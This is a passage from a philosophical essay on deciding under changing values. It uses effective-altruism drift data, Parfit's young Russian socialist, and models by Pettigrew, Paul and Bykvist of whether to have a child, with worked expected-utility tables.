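| 0.50 | $10,000 | $6,381 | $9,125 |
| 0.70 | $10,000 | $8,934 | $10,342 |
| 0.80 | $10,000 | $10,210 | $10,950 |
| 0.95 | $10,000 | $12,125 | $11,862 |

The fund is now better than giving today only if p is above 0.64. If she already knows which charity she wants to support, the fund's only advantage is the investment return.

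Savoie applies similar reasoning to careers. Some altruists plan to spend eight years building skills and contacts in an ordinary job before moving to one that helps people. If half of such people lose their altruism every five years, only a third will still be altruistic after eight, so the later job has to do three times as much good to make up for it. He suggests acquiring skills that are harder to use outside altruistic work, for example by studying development economics instead of economics in general, so that it becomes harder to leave.

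### A count of 38 altruists

Savoie based the figure of half in five years on his own acquaintances. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to find the ways to help others that do the most good. He counted people he had met in his first year in the movement who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by working for an effective altruism organisation or pledging a tenth of their income. He called the most dedicated "50% donors" and the others "10% donors", though the labels reflected how large a part altruism played in their lives, not just how much money they gave.

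Five years later, 9 of the 16 "50% donors" and 8 of the 22 "10% donors" were still about as involved as before. The other 21 people (55%) had drifted. (Savoie puts the drift rates for the two groups at about 30% and 60%, but his counts give 44% and 64%.) He had talked to many of them about it, and most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Like new gym members, donors can't rely on feeling certain, because the people who drifted had felt certain too.

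If these 38 people were a random sample, the true share who stay would probably lie between 29% and 61%, well short of the 78% that waiting requires. But they were people Savoie knew, and he judged who had changed. He suspects that the real rate of leaving is higher, because he tends to stay friends with the dedicated. On the other hand, people join a movement when they are unusually keen, and some would become less keen afterwards even if their long-run level of altruism never changed. That may not fully explain the losses, since nobody in the less dedicated group became more dedicated.

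The figures also make partial changes look like complete ones. When readers asked what had happened to the seven people who left the top group, Savoie said that about three-quarters, or about five people, had moved to the 10% group. That leaves only two of the original sixteen who had stopped altogether. If we take the labels literally, and suppose that someone who drops from 50% to 10% would give away a fifth of the money she had set aside, the top group would give 62.5% of its savings. With five years' growth, that comes to 80% of what the group could have given at the start. This is still less than giving now, but more than the 72% we get by assuming that all seven would give nothing.

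### Leaving a movement

Several readers also objected that Savoie had measured involvement in a movement rather than altruism. One knew seven people who had left. Five were as altruistic as ever, and had left because they disliked the social atmosphere or thought the movement ineffective. Another reader, who had recently had a baby, wrote that people she had known for years now assumed she no longer cared about having an impact, but that nobody assumed this about the baby's father.

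Savoie replied that he used "value drift" for changes in what people do as well as in what they value, because one tends to lead to the other. He illustrated this with a story that combines several real cases. A student runs her university's effective altruism group, has a hard year, and lets the group lapse. She starts seeing a man who doesn't share her interest in charity, and takes a consulting job that she says will be useful experience. She spends her first pay cheques on moving house and saves the next ones. She ends up giving away a little over 1% of her income, and knows that her younger self would be disappointed. It's hard to say when her values changed. At first she may have been more like Professor Procrastinate, who still wants to write the review but doesn't start it.

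Like someone considering a gym contract, a donor deciding whether to give the $10,000 now doesn't need to know which of these would happen to her. Leaving the movement matters only if it makes the money less likely to reach the charity. But the remedy depends on the cause. A standing order from her bank account will help if she keeps putting off giving, but she will cancel it if she has stopped caring.

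Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, collected better figures, though most were still for involvement. Todd, who worked at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, counted people as dropping out only if they had left the community and stopped doing work that its members consider valuable. Of 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, including one of the 24 speakers. Surveys of the wider movement suggest a much higher rate. About 1,500 people answered a survey in 2014, but in 2018 only 885 respondents said that they had joined by 2014. This suggests that 40% had left in four years, although some of them may only have stopped answering surveys.

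Todd used these and other samples to roughly estimate how many people become less involved within five years. The last column of the table shows the result of applying these estimates to the $10,000, pessimistically assuming that anyone who becomes less involved gives nothing.

| Group | Become less involved in five years | Expected gift after investing $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with close ties to other members | 10% | $11,487 |
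| The 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | $10,210 |
| Enthusiasts with fewer ties | 30% | $8,934 |
| People who took the 10% pledge but do little else | 40% | $7,658 |

Todd warns that the estimates aren't robust. He thinks having friends and colleagues in the movement is a better predictor of staying than declared dedication. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that making such friends would keep a donor altruistic, since people who are going to stay may be more likely to make them. He also expects people to drift less the longer they have been involved. If so, a donor who should give immediately at twenty-five may do better at forty to invest and give later.

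### Measuring generosity itself

Researchers outside the movement have tracked altruism more directly. Eckel, Sinha and Wilson (2023), in *The evolution of preferences and charitable giving*, followed a group of students for five years, from before they started university until a year after they graduated. They used survey questions and choices with real money, and gave the students three opportunities to donate to charity. Both altruism and donations declined over the university years. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including changes in how the students saw the charities and growing familiarity with experiments. They also found a "giving type": people who gave once tended to give on the other occasions. A student can therefore remain among the more generous in her year while giving less than she used to.

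In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (2025), Frei, Wehrli and colleagues studied *social value orientation*, the weight a person gives to other people's gains compared with their own. In 2015 they recruited 1,009 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs, and 397 were still taking part four years later. Participants made six decisions about dividing points between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and received real money for one decision. On average, they became slightly more selfish.

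The study also measured whether people kept their places in the ranking from most to least generous. The correlation between the earlier and later rankings was 0.58 over four years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place and 0 would mean that the earlier ranking didn't help predict the later one. But the correlation was only 0.79 over one week, too short a time for many people's values to change much, so a good deal of the movement must be noise. Dividing 0.58 by 0.79 roughly corrects for this noise and gives a stability of about 0.73.

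That isn't a persistence credence, because a person can keep her rank while her generosity falls below the level at which she would give the money away. The stakes were also tiny, with 100 points worth 50 cents. Participants were fairly consistent over the four years in whether they considered the stranger's gain at all, with correlations of up to 0.55 on single decisions. They were much less consistent in choosing between treating the stranger as an equal and putting the stranger first, where the correlation was 0.24. Single decisions are noisy, so we shouldn't make too much of this difference, but it is relevant to people with demanding plans, and it resembles what happened in Savoie's count, where most of the seven "50% donors" who drifted kept some commitment to altruism and gave up the most demanding part.

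### A young man gives away his older self's land

So far the donor has treated a change in her values as a loss, because she judges it by the values she has now. Her older self might disagree. Parfit (1984) describes such a disagreement in *Reasons and Persons*, in a story that Hedden later adapted. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can't be revoked without his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

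Most of us think that someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Exceptions include a smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and now begs for one. Parfit attributes this to addiction, which clouds the smoker's judgement. When nobody's judgement is clouded, the later instruction overrides the earlier one. For example, a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call off the attack. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife seems free to consent.

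Parfit thinks she may reasonably believe she isn't. In his view, a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, including links of memory, character and intention, and these links can weaken. The wife made her promise to a young man whose ideals were central to him, and her husband is now at most that man's "later self". She may therefore feel bound as she would by a promise to someone who has died, with nobody left who can release her from it.

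In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses this against the young man. If he and his later self are so different that the later self can't release his wife from a promise she made to the young man, then the young man shouldn't be able to sign away the later self's inheritance. Parfit himself says it is plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that some twenty years have presumably changed the wife too, so perhaps she is no longer bound by her younger self's promise. She may also no longer be married, since her vows were to last until her husband's death and she regards the man who received them as gone.

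The point about the inheritance is the serious one. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit argues that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, using the example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. If the older Russian is like another person, he needs protection too, and we don't usually let people give away someone else's estate because they have a good use for it. A defender of the young man could answer that if he had inherited the land at once, he could have given it away immediately, and no older self could have complained of theft. That seems right, and it suggests that a donor who gives away $10,000 of her own money today needs much less justification than one who binds herself now to give away part of the income she will earn at fifty.

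The story may also appeal to us partly because we approve of the young man's cause. In Parfit's first version, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man spoke only of his "later self". Parfit added "corrupted" in the 1984 version. Suppose instead that a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give the peasants any land, and that he grew kinder with age. Few of us would want her to keep the promise.

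### Whose ideals should count

The older Russian can argue that a desire he no longer has gives him no reason to act. Parfit gives an example from his own life. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would later prefer another career. He then lost the desire, without deciding that poetry mattered any less. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. The older Russian's case is stronger, because he has also rejected the ideals his old desire depended on.

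The young Russian has an equally good argument. Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel the example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If these were only tastes, he might give both sets equal weight and avoid signing any petition that could embarrass him later. But if he thinks that values can be better or worse justified, and that his future values are worthless, Parfit holds that it would be irrational to give them the same weight as his present values.

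These arguments don't contradict each other. Each man should act on the ideals he has at the time, so the young one should sign and the old one should try to get out of what he signed. The young man wins only because he acts first. To decide whether he should use that advantage, we need to know which of them is more likely to be right.

One of Savoie's readers thought that the older self would usually be the one to trust. If all we know is that someone thought a plan was a good idea and three years later thought it wasn't, we would probably trust the later opinion. Another reader described a person who drops from giving half to giving a tenth after starting a family, and says that their spouse and children now matter more. They don't regret the change, and their younger self might not have been disappointed either if they could have foreseen it, in which case there was never anything to guard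 against.

Experience doesn't always improve people. Parfit observes that people often lose their ideals, and that many poets select their own work less well with each new edition. A third reader pointed out that taking no precautions isn't neutral, because it means accepting whatever happens to one's values.

Parfit doubts that we should assume in general either that people grow wiser or that they grow less wise. He argues that if the young Russian doubts his own judgement, the young Russian has no reason to favour his own future opinion over anyone else's. If he gives his future ideals as much weight as his present ones, he should give the same weight to the ideals of every other person who is as likely to be right, and he could start by talking to some thoughtful landowners now.

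### If the change might be an improvement

Let m be the young man's credence that, if his ideals change, the change will be *moral learning*, meaning that he will have understood something about what matters that he now misses. If instead he is corrupted and keeps the land, the loss is D. If he has learned better and the land is already gone, the loss is F. With a cost of c for the arrangement, binding is worthwhile when

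(1 − p)[(1 − m)D − mF] > c

Suppose that c is 10 and that D and F are both 100, so that a mistaken gift would be as bad as a mistaken refusal. The table gives the net value of binding.

| Credence that a change would be learning (m) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 20 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.7 | −46 | −30 | −14 |

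Suppose mistakenly giving the land away would be as bad as mistakenly keeping it. When m is below 0.5, the case for binding gets stronger as a change becomes more likely. At 0.5 the risks of the two mistakes cancel out, so binding has a cost but no expected benefit. Above 0.5, a likely change is a reason not to bind, because his later self would probably know better. If mistakenly giving the land away would be only half as bad as mistakenly keeping it, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

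Can a convinced socialist give m a high value? Parfit argues that someone who can predict a particular change of mind and believes the new view will be better justified has in effect already changed his mind. So the young man can't remain a socialist while being sure that he will rightly become a conservative. He can still think that he might be wrong, and that he would be more likely to change his mind if he were.

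How much more likely depends on what would change it. Suppose he is 80% sure that his ideals are right. If a comfortable life would wear them down whether they were right or not, then losing them would be no evidence against them, and m is 0.2. But suppose that he would give them up mainly because of arguments and experience, with a 60% chance if they are mistaken and a 5% chance if they are sound. Then

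m = (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

and he shouldn't bind himself, although he is still 80% sure that he is right. The timing counts against the older Russian, who stops believing in sharing out land at about the time he comes to own some. A donor can ask the same about herself. Giving up on a charity because a careful trial found that it didn't work is probably learning, and giving up on it while choosing a bigger house probably isn't. Having a child is harder to classify, since a parent may discover how much another person can matter and also acquires a strong motive to keep the money.

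The young man could have asked his wife for a weaker promise, to refuse unless his reasons would have impressed him at twenty-five. She might not have been a good judge of that, but it would have left him some way to act on what he learned. A donor-advised fund is a similar compromise. An older donor can redirect the money if she discovers that another charity does more good, but she can't take it back if she discovers that she owes it to her family. A donor who takes that possibility seriously could put most of the $10,000 in the fund and keep the rest, since the first few thousand dollars would probably matter most to her family.

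## Becoming a parent, where the choice changes the preferences

Having a child may itself change what a person wants, whereas the donor's values may fade whatever she does with her money. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt. He would now dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their child more. If that happened to him, life as a parent would suit him much better than it would now.

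Suppose a woman in this position values staying childless at 10 and having a child at 4. If having the child changes her preferences, she will then value it at 20.

### A credence for each choice

The woman's persistence credence depends on whether she has a child, just as the sailor's would depend on whether she owned a boat if owning one would deepen her love of sailing. The expected utility formula can handle this dependence. Let p be the woman's credence that her present preferences will survive *if she has a child*, and assume for now that they are certain to survive if she doesn't.

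The bigger difficulty is that she may be glad of the change. In the sailor's calculation, L was the value of a boat the sailor no longer wanted, and it was low. By this woman's present utilities, a child is worth 4 whether or not her preferences change. G and L are then equal, the threshold formula divides by zero, and she should stay childless at any value of p. By the utilities she would have as a parent, the change makes having the child worthwhile, so the more confident she is that her preferences will stay the same, the less reason she has to have one.

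She should first check what she wants now. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. If she wants free evenings only for as long as she would enjoy them, losing both the evenings and the taste for them is no worse for her, even by her present preferences. Ideals are unconditional. Bykvist wants his future self to be honest and healthy even if that self has become dishonest and lazy. The 4 in the example is for a woman whose objections to parenthood are at least partly unconditional.

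### Whether she can know what it is worth

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, doubts that a prospective parent can assign a numerical value to having a child. People naturally make this choice by imagining what being a parent would be like for them, but Paul argues that choosing this way isn't rational, whether they decide to have a child or stay childless.

Paul's argument relies on the idea of a *transformative experience*. As *Choosing to be changed* explains, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their preferences or point of view. Paul thinks having a child does both, so the woman can't tell beforehand what it will be like or how she will feel about it once it has changed her. Paul compares the woman's choice to deciding whether to become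 a vampire.

The argument covers only choices that people base on what the experience would be like. It doesn't apply to a queen who has a child because the throne needs an heir, an example that *Choosing to be changed* takes from Elizabeth Barnes. For people it does cover, Paul suggests choosing for the sake of *revelation*. They can know whether they value finding out who they would become, and can decide whether to have a child on that basis.

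This seems a weak basis for the decision. Having a child, emigrating and joining a monastery would all be revealing, so a taste for discovery doesn't obviously favour one of them. Deciding this way also leaves out other people. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in Syria. She can't imagine what it would be like, but she knows she values helping people who need a doctor, and that is a good reason to go. Prospective parents can similarly ask what they already care about and whether they could justify the choice to the people it will affect, presumably including the child.

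Other philosophers think Paul is too pessimistic about our ability to estimate how desirable a new experience would be. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough for us to know partly what they would be like, and that this is often enough to assign credences about how desirable we would find them. Sharadin (2015) likewise thinks that the ordinary way of deciding requires only reasonable expectations about what an experience would be like.

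The woman in the example can be unsure how much a child would be worth to her changed self. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it would be worth 30 and a 40% chance that it would be worth 5, the average is still 20. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* proposes this kind of approach, in which people have credences about their own future utilities as well as about the world. They can base these credences on statistics and on what parents tell them, even if they can't imagine the experience.

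Paul (2019) questions how good this evidence is, and whether anyone should make an irreversible decision based on testimony. The worry is fair, but poor evidence is a problem for many decisions and doesn't make it impossible to assign a credence. More unusually, this testimony comes from people whose preferences have already changed. A contented vampire may truthfully report what being a vampire is worth to vampires, but the person asking still has to decide how much that matters.

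### What parents report

In 2013 Gallup asked Americans aged 45 and over how many children they would have if they could start again, and about 7% of the parents said none. Konrad Piotrowski published two Polish surveys in 2021, each with about 1,200 parents, in which 13.6% and 10.7% regretted having children.

These figures may be too low, because admitting to regret can sound like wishing one's children away. The questions also differ, and a parent may say they would do things differently next time without feeling much regret now. An exhausted parent of a toddler may also answer differently in twenty years.

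Even an accurate figure would not be the woman's p. Most people who have children wanted them, so many parents without regrets never changed their preferences. As with divorce, the rate among people like her can also be much higher than the overall rate. If 12 of 40 parents who had doubts regret having children, and 1 of 60 who had no doubts does, the overall rate is 13% but the rate among doubters is 30%. Regret also isn't quite the same as unchanged preferences, since someone can come to love being a parent and still regret what it did to their marriage.

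Evidence on self-forecasting suggests that people also tend to underestimate how much they will change. This error, which leads people to join gyms too readily, would make this woman too reluctant to have a child.

### Averaging the selves

Suppose she has a reasonable estimate of p. She still needs to know whether a child is worth 4 or 20 if her preferences change. Pettigrew's answer is to take an average. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group with different values, who have to make one decision together. In each possible state of the world, the utility of an outcome is

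U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities the person has at different times in that state, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. They then calculate expected utility as usual, using these averages.

Pettigrew averages only the utilities of a person's different selves, and uses her present credences. He thinks rational present credences already take account of what the person expects to believe later. Her selves also all aim to believe what is true, so none of them can complain if a decision rests on the best current estimate, though a later self could complain if it ignored what she wanted.

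Let w be the weight the woman gives to the self she would become, with the rest on her present self. If having a child changes her, it is worth 4(1 − w) + 20w, or 4 + 16w. If it doesn't, it is worth 4 to both selves. So having the child is better when

4 + 16w(1 − p) > 10

| Weight on the changed self (w) | Worth of a child if she changes | Having the child is better if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | never |
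| 0.375 | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | 12 | p is below 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 16 | p is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | p is below 0.625 |

At a credence of 0.4, having the child is worth 8.8 with equal weights, so she should stay childless. With all the weight on the changed self, having the child is worth 13.6 and she should have it, although her prospects are the same in both cases.

This sum leaves out the changed self's opinion of the childless life, because that self will never exist if the woman stays childless. But her preferences may change even if she stays childless. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she will come to long for a child and will then value her childless life at 0. With equal weights, staying childless is worth 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 8, and having the child is better if p is below 0.5 instead of 0.25.

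Past selves can matter too. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew would give them some weight when we are benefiting from sacrifices they made. Perhaps the woman saved hard in her twenties for a family she then badly wanted, and now lives comfortably on the money. Say that her past self valued having a child at 20 and staying childless at 0. If that self gets a weight of 0.2, and the present and later selves get 0.4 each, staying childless falls to 8 and having the child is better at any p below 0.875. (This goes back to assuming that a childless life wouldn't change her.)

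Pettigrew admits that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His preferences will adapt to whichever temperament he comes to think more likely. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes the two temperaments, adopting scores 0.

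The detailed description gives 0 in his draft because he allows a one-in-three chance that he will become certain of Sophie's temperament and be wrong. If we instead use the probabilities his other assumptions imply, his certainty is always correct and the detailed description also gives 2. The general worry remains, because he proves that the descriptions agree only under a condition that won't always hold.

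### One scale for two selves

The table assumes that the changed self's 20 is on the same scale as the present self's 10. The sailor's threshold didn't depend on the choice of scale because all her utilities came from one set of preferences, but the woman's come from two. If we halve all the changed self's utilities, her preferences and choices stay the same, but a child is now worth only 10 to her. Having the child is then no better than staying childless, whatever the weights.

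One of the methods Pettigrew considers is the *zero-one rule*, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This doesn't help much here. If having a child and staying childless are the only two outcomes, staying childless scores 1, because the present self prefers it and she would keep her present preferences, so having a child cannot score higher. The rule also treats someone who mildly prefers her life as equal to someone who adores it, which removes the difference that might make parenthood worth choosing.

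Bykvist thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, since we compare attitudes like these all the time. It makes sense to say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about how to explain it. He suggests measuring how strongly each self favours her life by how much she prefers it to something she is indifferent to. We would still have to compare the strengths of the two preferences, though not in every case. If one self would hate her life and the other would like hers, we know which is better off without a common unit of strength.

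This is persuasive when the differences are large, but it gives less support to a calculation that depends on whether the changed self's number is 16 or 20.

### Who sets the weights

Burri's main complaint is that Pettigrew's rule places no rational constraint on the weights except that they add up to 1. In the example, that allows everything from never having the child to having it at a credence of 0.6. Burri grants that Pettigrew has advice about which weights are reasonable, which is to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, with similar values and shared memories.

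For a prospective parent, this has the odd consequence that the more a child would transform her, the less her transformed self would count. If the weight on that self falls to 0.3, a child is worth 8.8 even if the change is certain, so she should stay childless. The advice thus stops her from giving much weight to the preferences she may hold for most of her life, though its defenders might say that it also protects her from becoming a stranger to herself.

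Burri tests the advice by reversing the case of Fernando, the man who could commit part of his pension to charity. Fernanda would now like to spend part of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give the money away. If closeness to her present self determines how much weight each self gets, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this only because it allows nearly any weighting.

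*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* proposes a more discriminating rule, which depends on the kind of value at stake. For a pleasure like Erik's trip to the theme park at ninety, people should use their future preferences, because the fun matters only while they are having it. For a political cause like the young Russian's, they should use their present views, because they think the later ones are mistaken. Friendships and careers are harder because people care about them even when they aren't enjoying them, so every self who cares should count, and preferences that last longer should count for more.

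Having a child involves all of these. How enjoyable bedtime stories are depends on the person reading them. The woman's present and future views both bear on whether a life with a family is good. And if she thinks it would be wrong to bring a child into the world, she has no reason to discount that conviction just because she would lose it. So she may need to weigh her present and future preferences differently for different parts of the decision.

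### How she would feel about the life she leads

Bykvist rejects the averaging. He imagines someone who would prefer to be unmarried if they married, because they would acquire exacting ideals of marriage, but would prefer to be married if they stayed single. They can't decide by asking what they will prefer, because that depends on what they choose, and they would need to know their choice before they could use those preferences to make it.

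His solution is to judge each life by the attitude the person would have to it while living it, and to ignore how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. His earlier paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* applies the same idea to what a person ought to do for their own good. In the example, this means comparing the childless woman's 10 with the changed parent's 20, which puts all the weight on the self she becomes. She should have the child if p is below 0.625.

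The view has a surprising implication for the surveys of regret. Here is one of Bykvist's cases, restated for a woman deciding whether to become a parent. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, and negative numbers mean that she dislikes it.

| | Her attitude to a childless life | Her attitude to life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays childless | 0 | −2 |
| If she has a child | 8 | 6 |

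Suppose a woman will prefer the childless life whether or not she has a child. If she became a parent, she would tell a survey that she would not choose to do it again. Yet she would like her life as a parent, whereas she would be largely indifferent to her life without a child. Bykvist concludes that she is better off as a parent. If he is right, researchers who want to advise her should ask parents and childless people how much they like their lives, as well as whether they would choose differently.

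Bykvist's reply to those who feel that her regret must count against parenthood is that it already does. The 6 represents her attitude to her whole life, including any regret she feels, so subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, challenges a version of the view that applies to different periods of one life. A young person who loves grapes and will later dislike them doesn't usually care whether their older self gets any. Their love of grapes only means that they would enjoy some now, and it is sensible to let each self judge their own grapes. But sometimes a young person does care what happens to their older self, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore that concern just because they will no longer have it when the event happens. Similarly, the woman may be happy for her later self to spend Saturdays at a playground but hate the thought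 of becoming someone who has given up her work. Bykvist's method gives that second attitude no weight if she does change.

It also seems to recommend a pill that would make her adore any life. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that the attitudes are rational and autonomous, but much then depends on whether a parent's new preferences are.

### Being glad for the wrong reason

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why the test matters. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who faces no such risk. She strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and will not wish she'd had the other one. Surely she should wait anyway. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it would come from her attachment to a particular child, and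 she could expect to feel it whichever child she had.

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that the usual models cannot represent differences like this. They represent a person's future as a tree, with the person's options, credences and utilities at each point. He describes two situations with the same tree, in which someone prefers one option now and can either keep that preference or have an experience with an even chance of reversing it.

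In one case, a person is reading a glossy brochure late in the evening and wants to book a €3,000 holiday. They could resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether they still want to go. Many people would sleep on it, because they distrust brochures. In the other case, the person is about to walk down a street of persistent hawkers selling ornaments they don't want. They could ignore the hawkers, or listen and perhaps end up buying something. Here it seems reasonable to ignore the hawkers and protect the preference they already have. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the numbers can recommend sleeping on the holiday and ignoring the hawkers.

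Spohn suggests the missing information is whether the later point of view would be better or worse than the present one for making the decision. It is better if the person has slept on the decision, for example, and worse if a hawker has worn them down. He doesn't think this comparison has to be objective, and he admits that building it into a formal theory would be much harder than pointing out that it is missing. He also concedes that someone could add detail to the trees until the two situations looked different, but he expects new examples would then raise the same problem.

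His criticism applies well to the woman's 4, 10 and 20. She may expect to change because she will get to know her child and discover how much another person can matter to her. Or she may expect to be exhausted and to talk herself into loving the life she is stuck with. The p could be 0.4 in both cases, yet she could reasonably give the changed self most of the weight in the first and very little in the second. Like the young Russian nobleman, she has to judge in advance whether the change would be an improvement, but becoming a parent may be the only way to find out.

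### When the credence is a range

A woman who takes all this seriously may be unable to give a single number for p. She might say only that it is between 0.1 and 0.5. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*.

This often makes no difference. If she puts all the weight on the changed self, the threshold is 0.625 and her whole range is below it, so she should have the child. With equal weights the threshold is 0.25, which falls inside her range. Having the child is then worth 11.2 at the low end of the range and 8 at the high end, compared with 10 for staying childless. If she is also unsure about the weights and would accept any w from 0.5 to 1, she gets a clear answer only when her whole range for p is below 0.25 or her whole range is at or above 0.625.

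Under a permissive rule, either choice is rational when the range straddles the threshold. This explains why a small bonus needn't settle the matter, as it would if the two options were exactly equal in value. If a better parental leave policy adds 0.5 to the value of having a child, the threshold moves from 0.25 to about 0.31, and she is still torn.

Adam Elga pointed out a well-known drawback of the permissive rule in 2010. Suppose someone has no precise credence in a claim. A friend offers them a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but if their range of credences is wide enough, the rule allows them to refuse each bet in turn. A couple could similarly spend their savings on fertility treatment, give up, and start again a year later, without learning anything or making a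 choice that the rule forbids. They should at least consider the series of decisions as a whole.

A cautious rule, which selects the option whose worst expected value is highest, doesn't automatically favour leaving things as they are. If the woman can be sure that staying childless is worth 10, the rule selects that, because having a child could be worth only 8. But if the chance that she will come to long for a child is anywhere from 0 to 60%, staying childless could be worth as little as 7 with equal weights, and the cautious choice is to have the child.

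She could also try to narrow the range by spending time with friends' children or talking to parents who had the same doubts. With the original numbers and equal weights, if she would otherwise stay childless, learning that p is 0.1 would gain her 1.2, and learning that it is 0.5 would gain her nothing. That possible gain justifies a few weekends of babysitting, but probably not several years of declining fertility. She would learn far more from fostering a child for a year, but her preferences might already have changed by the end of it.
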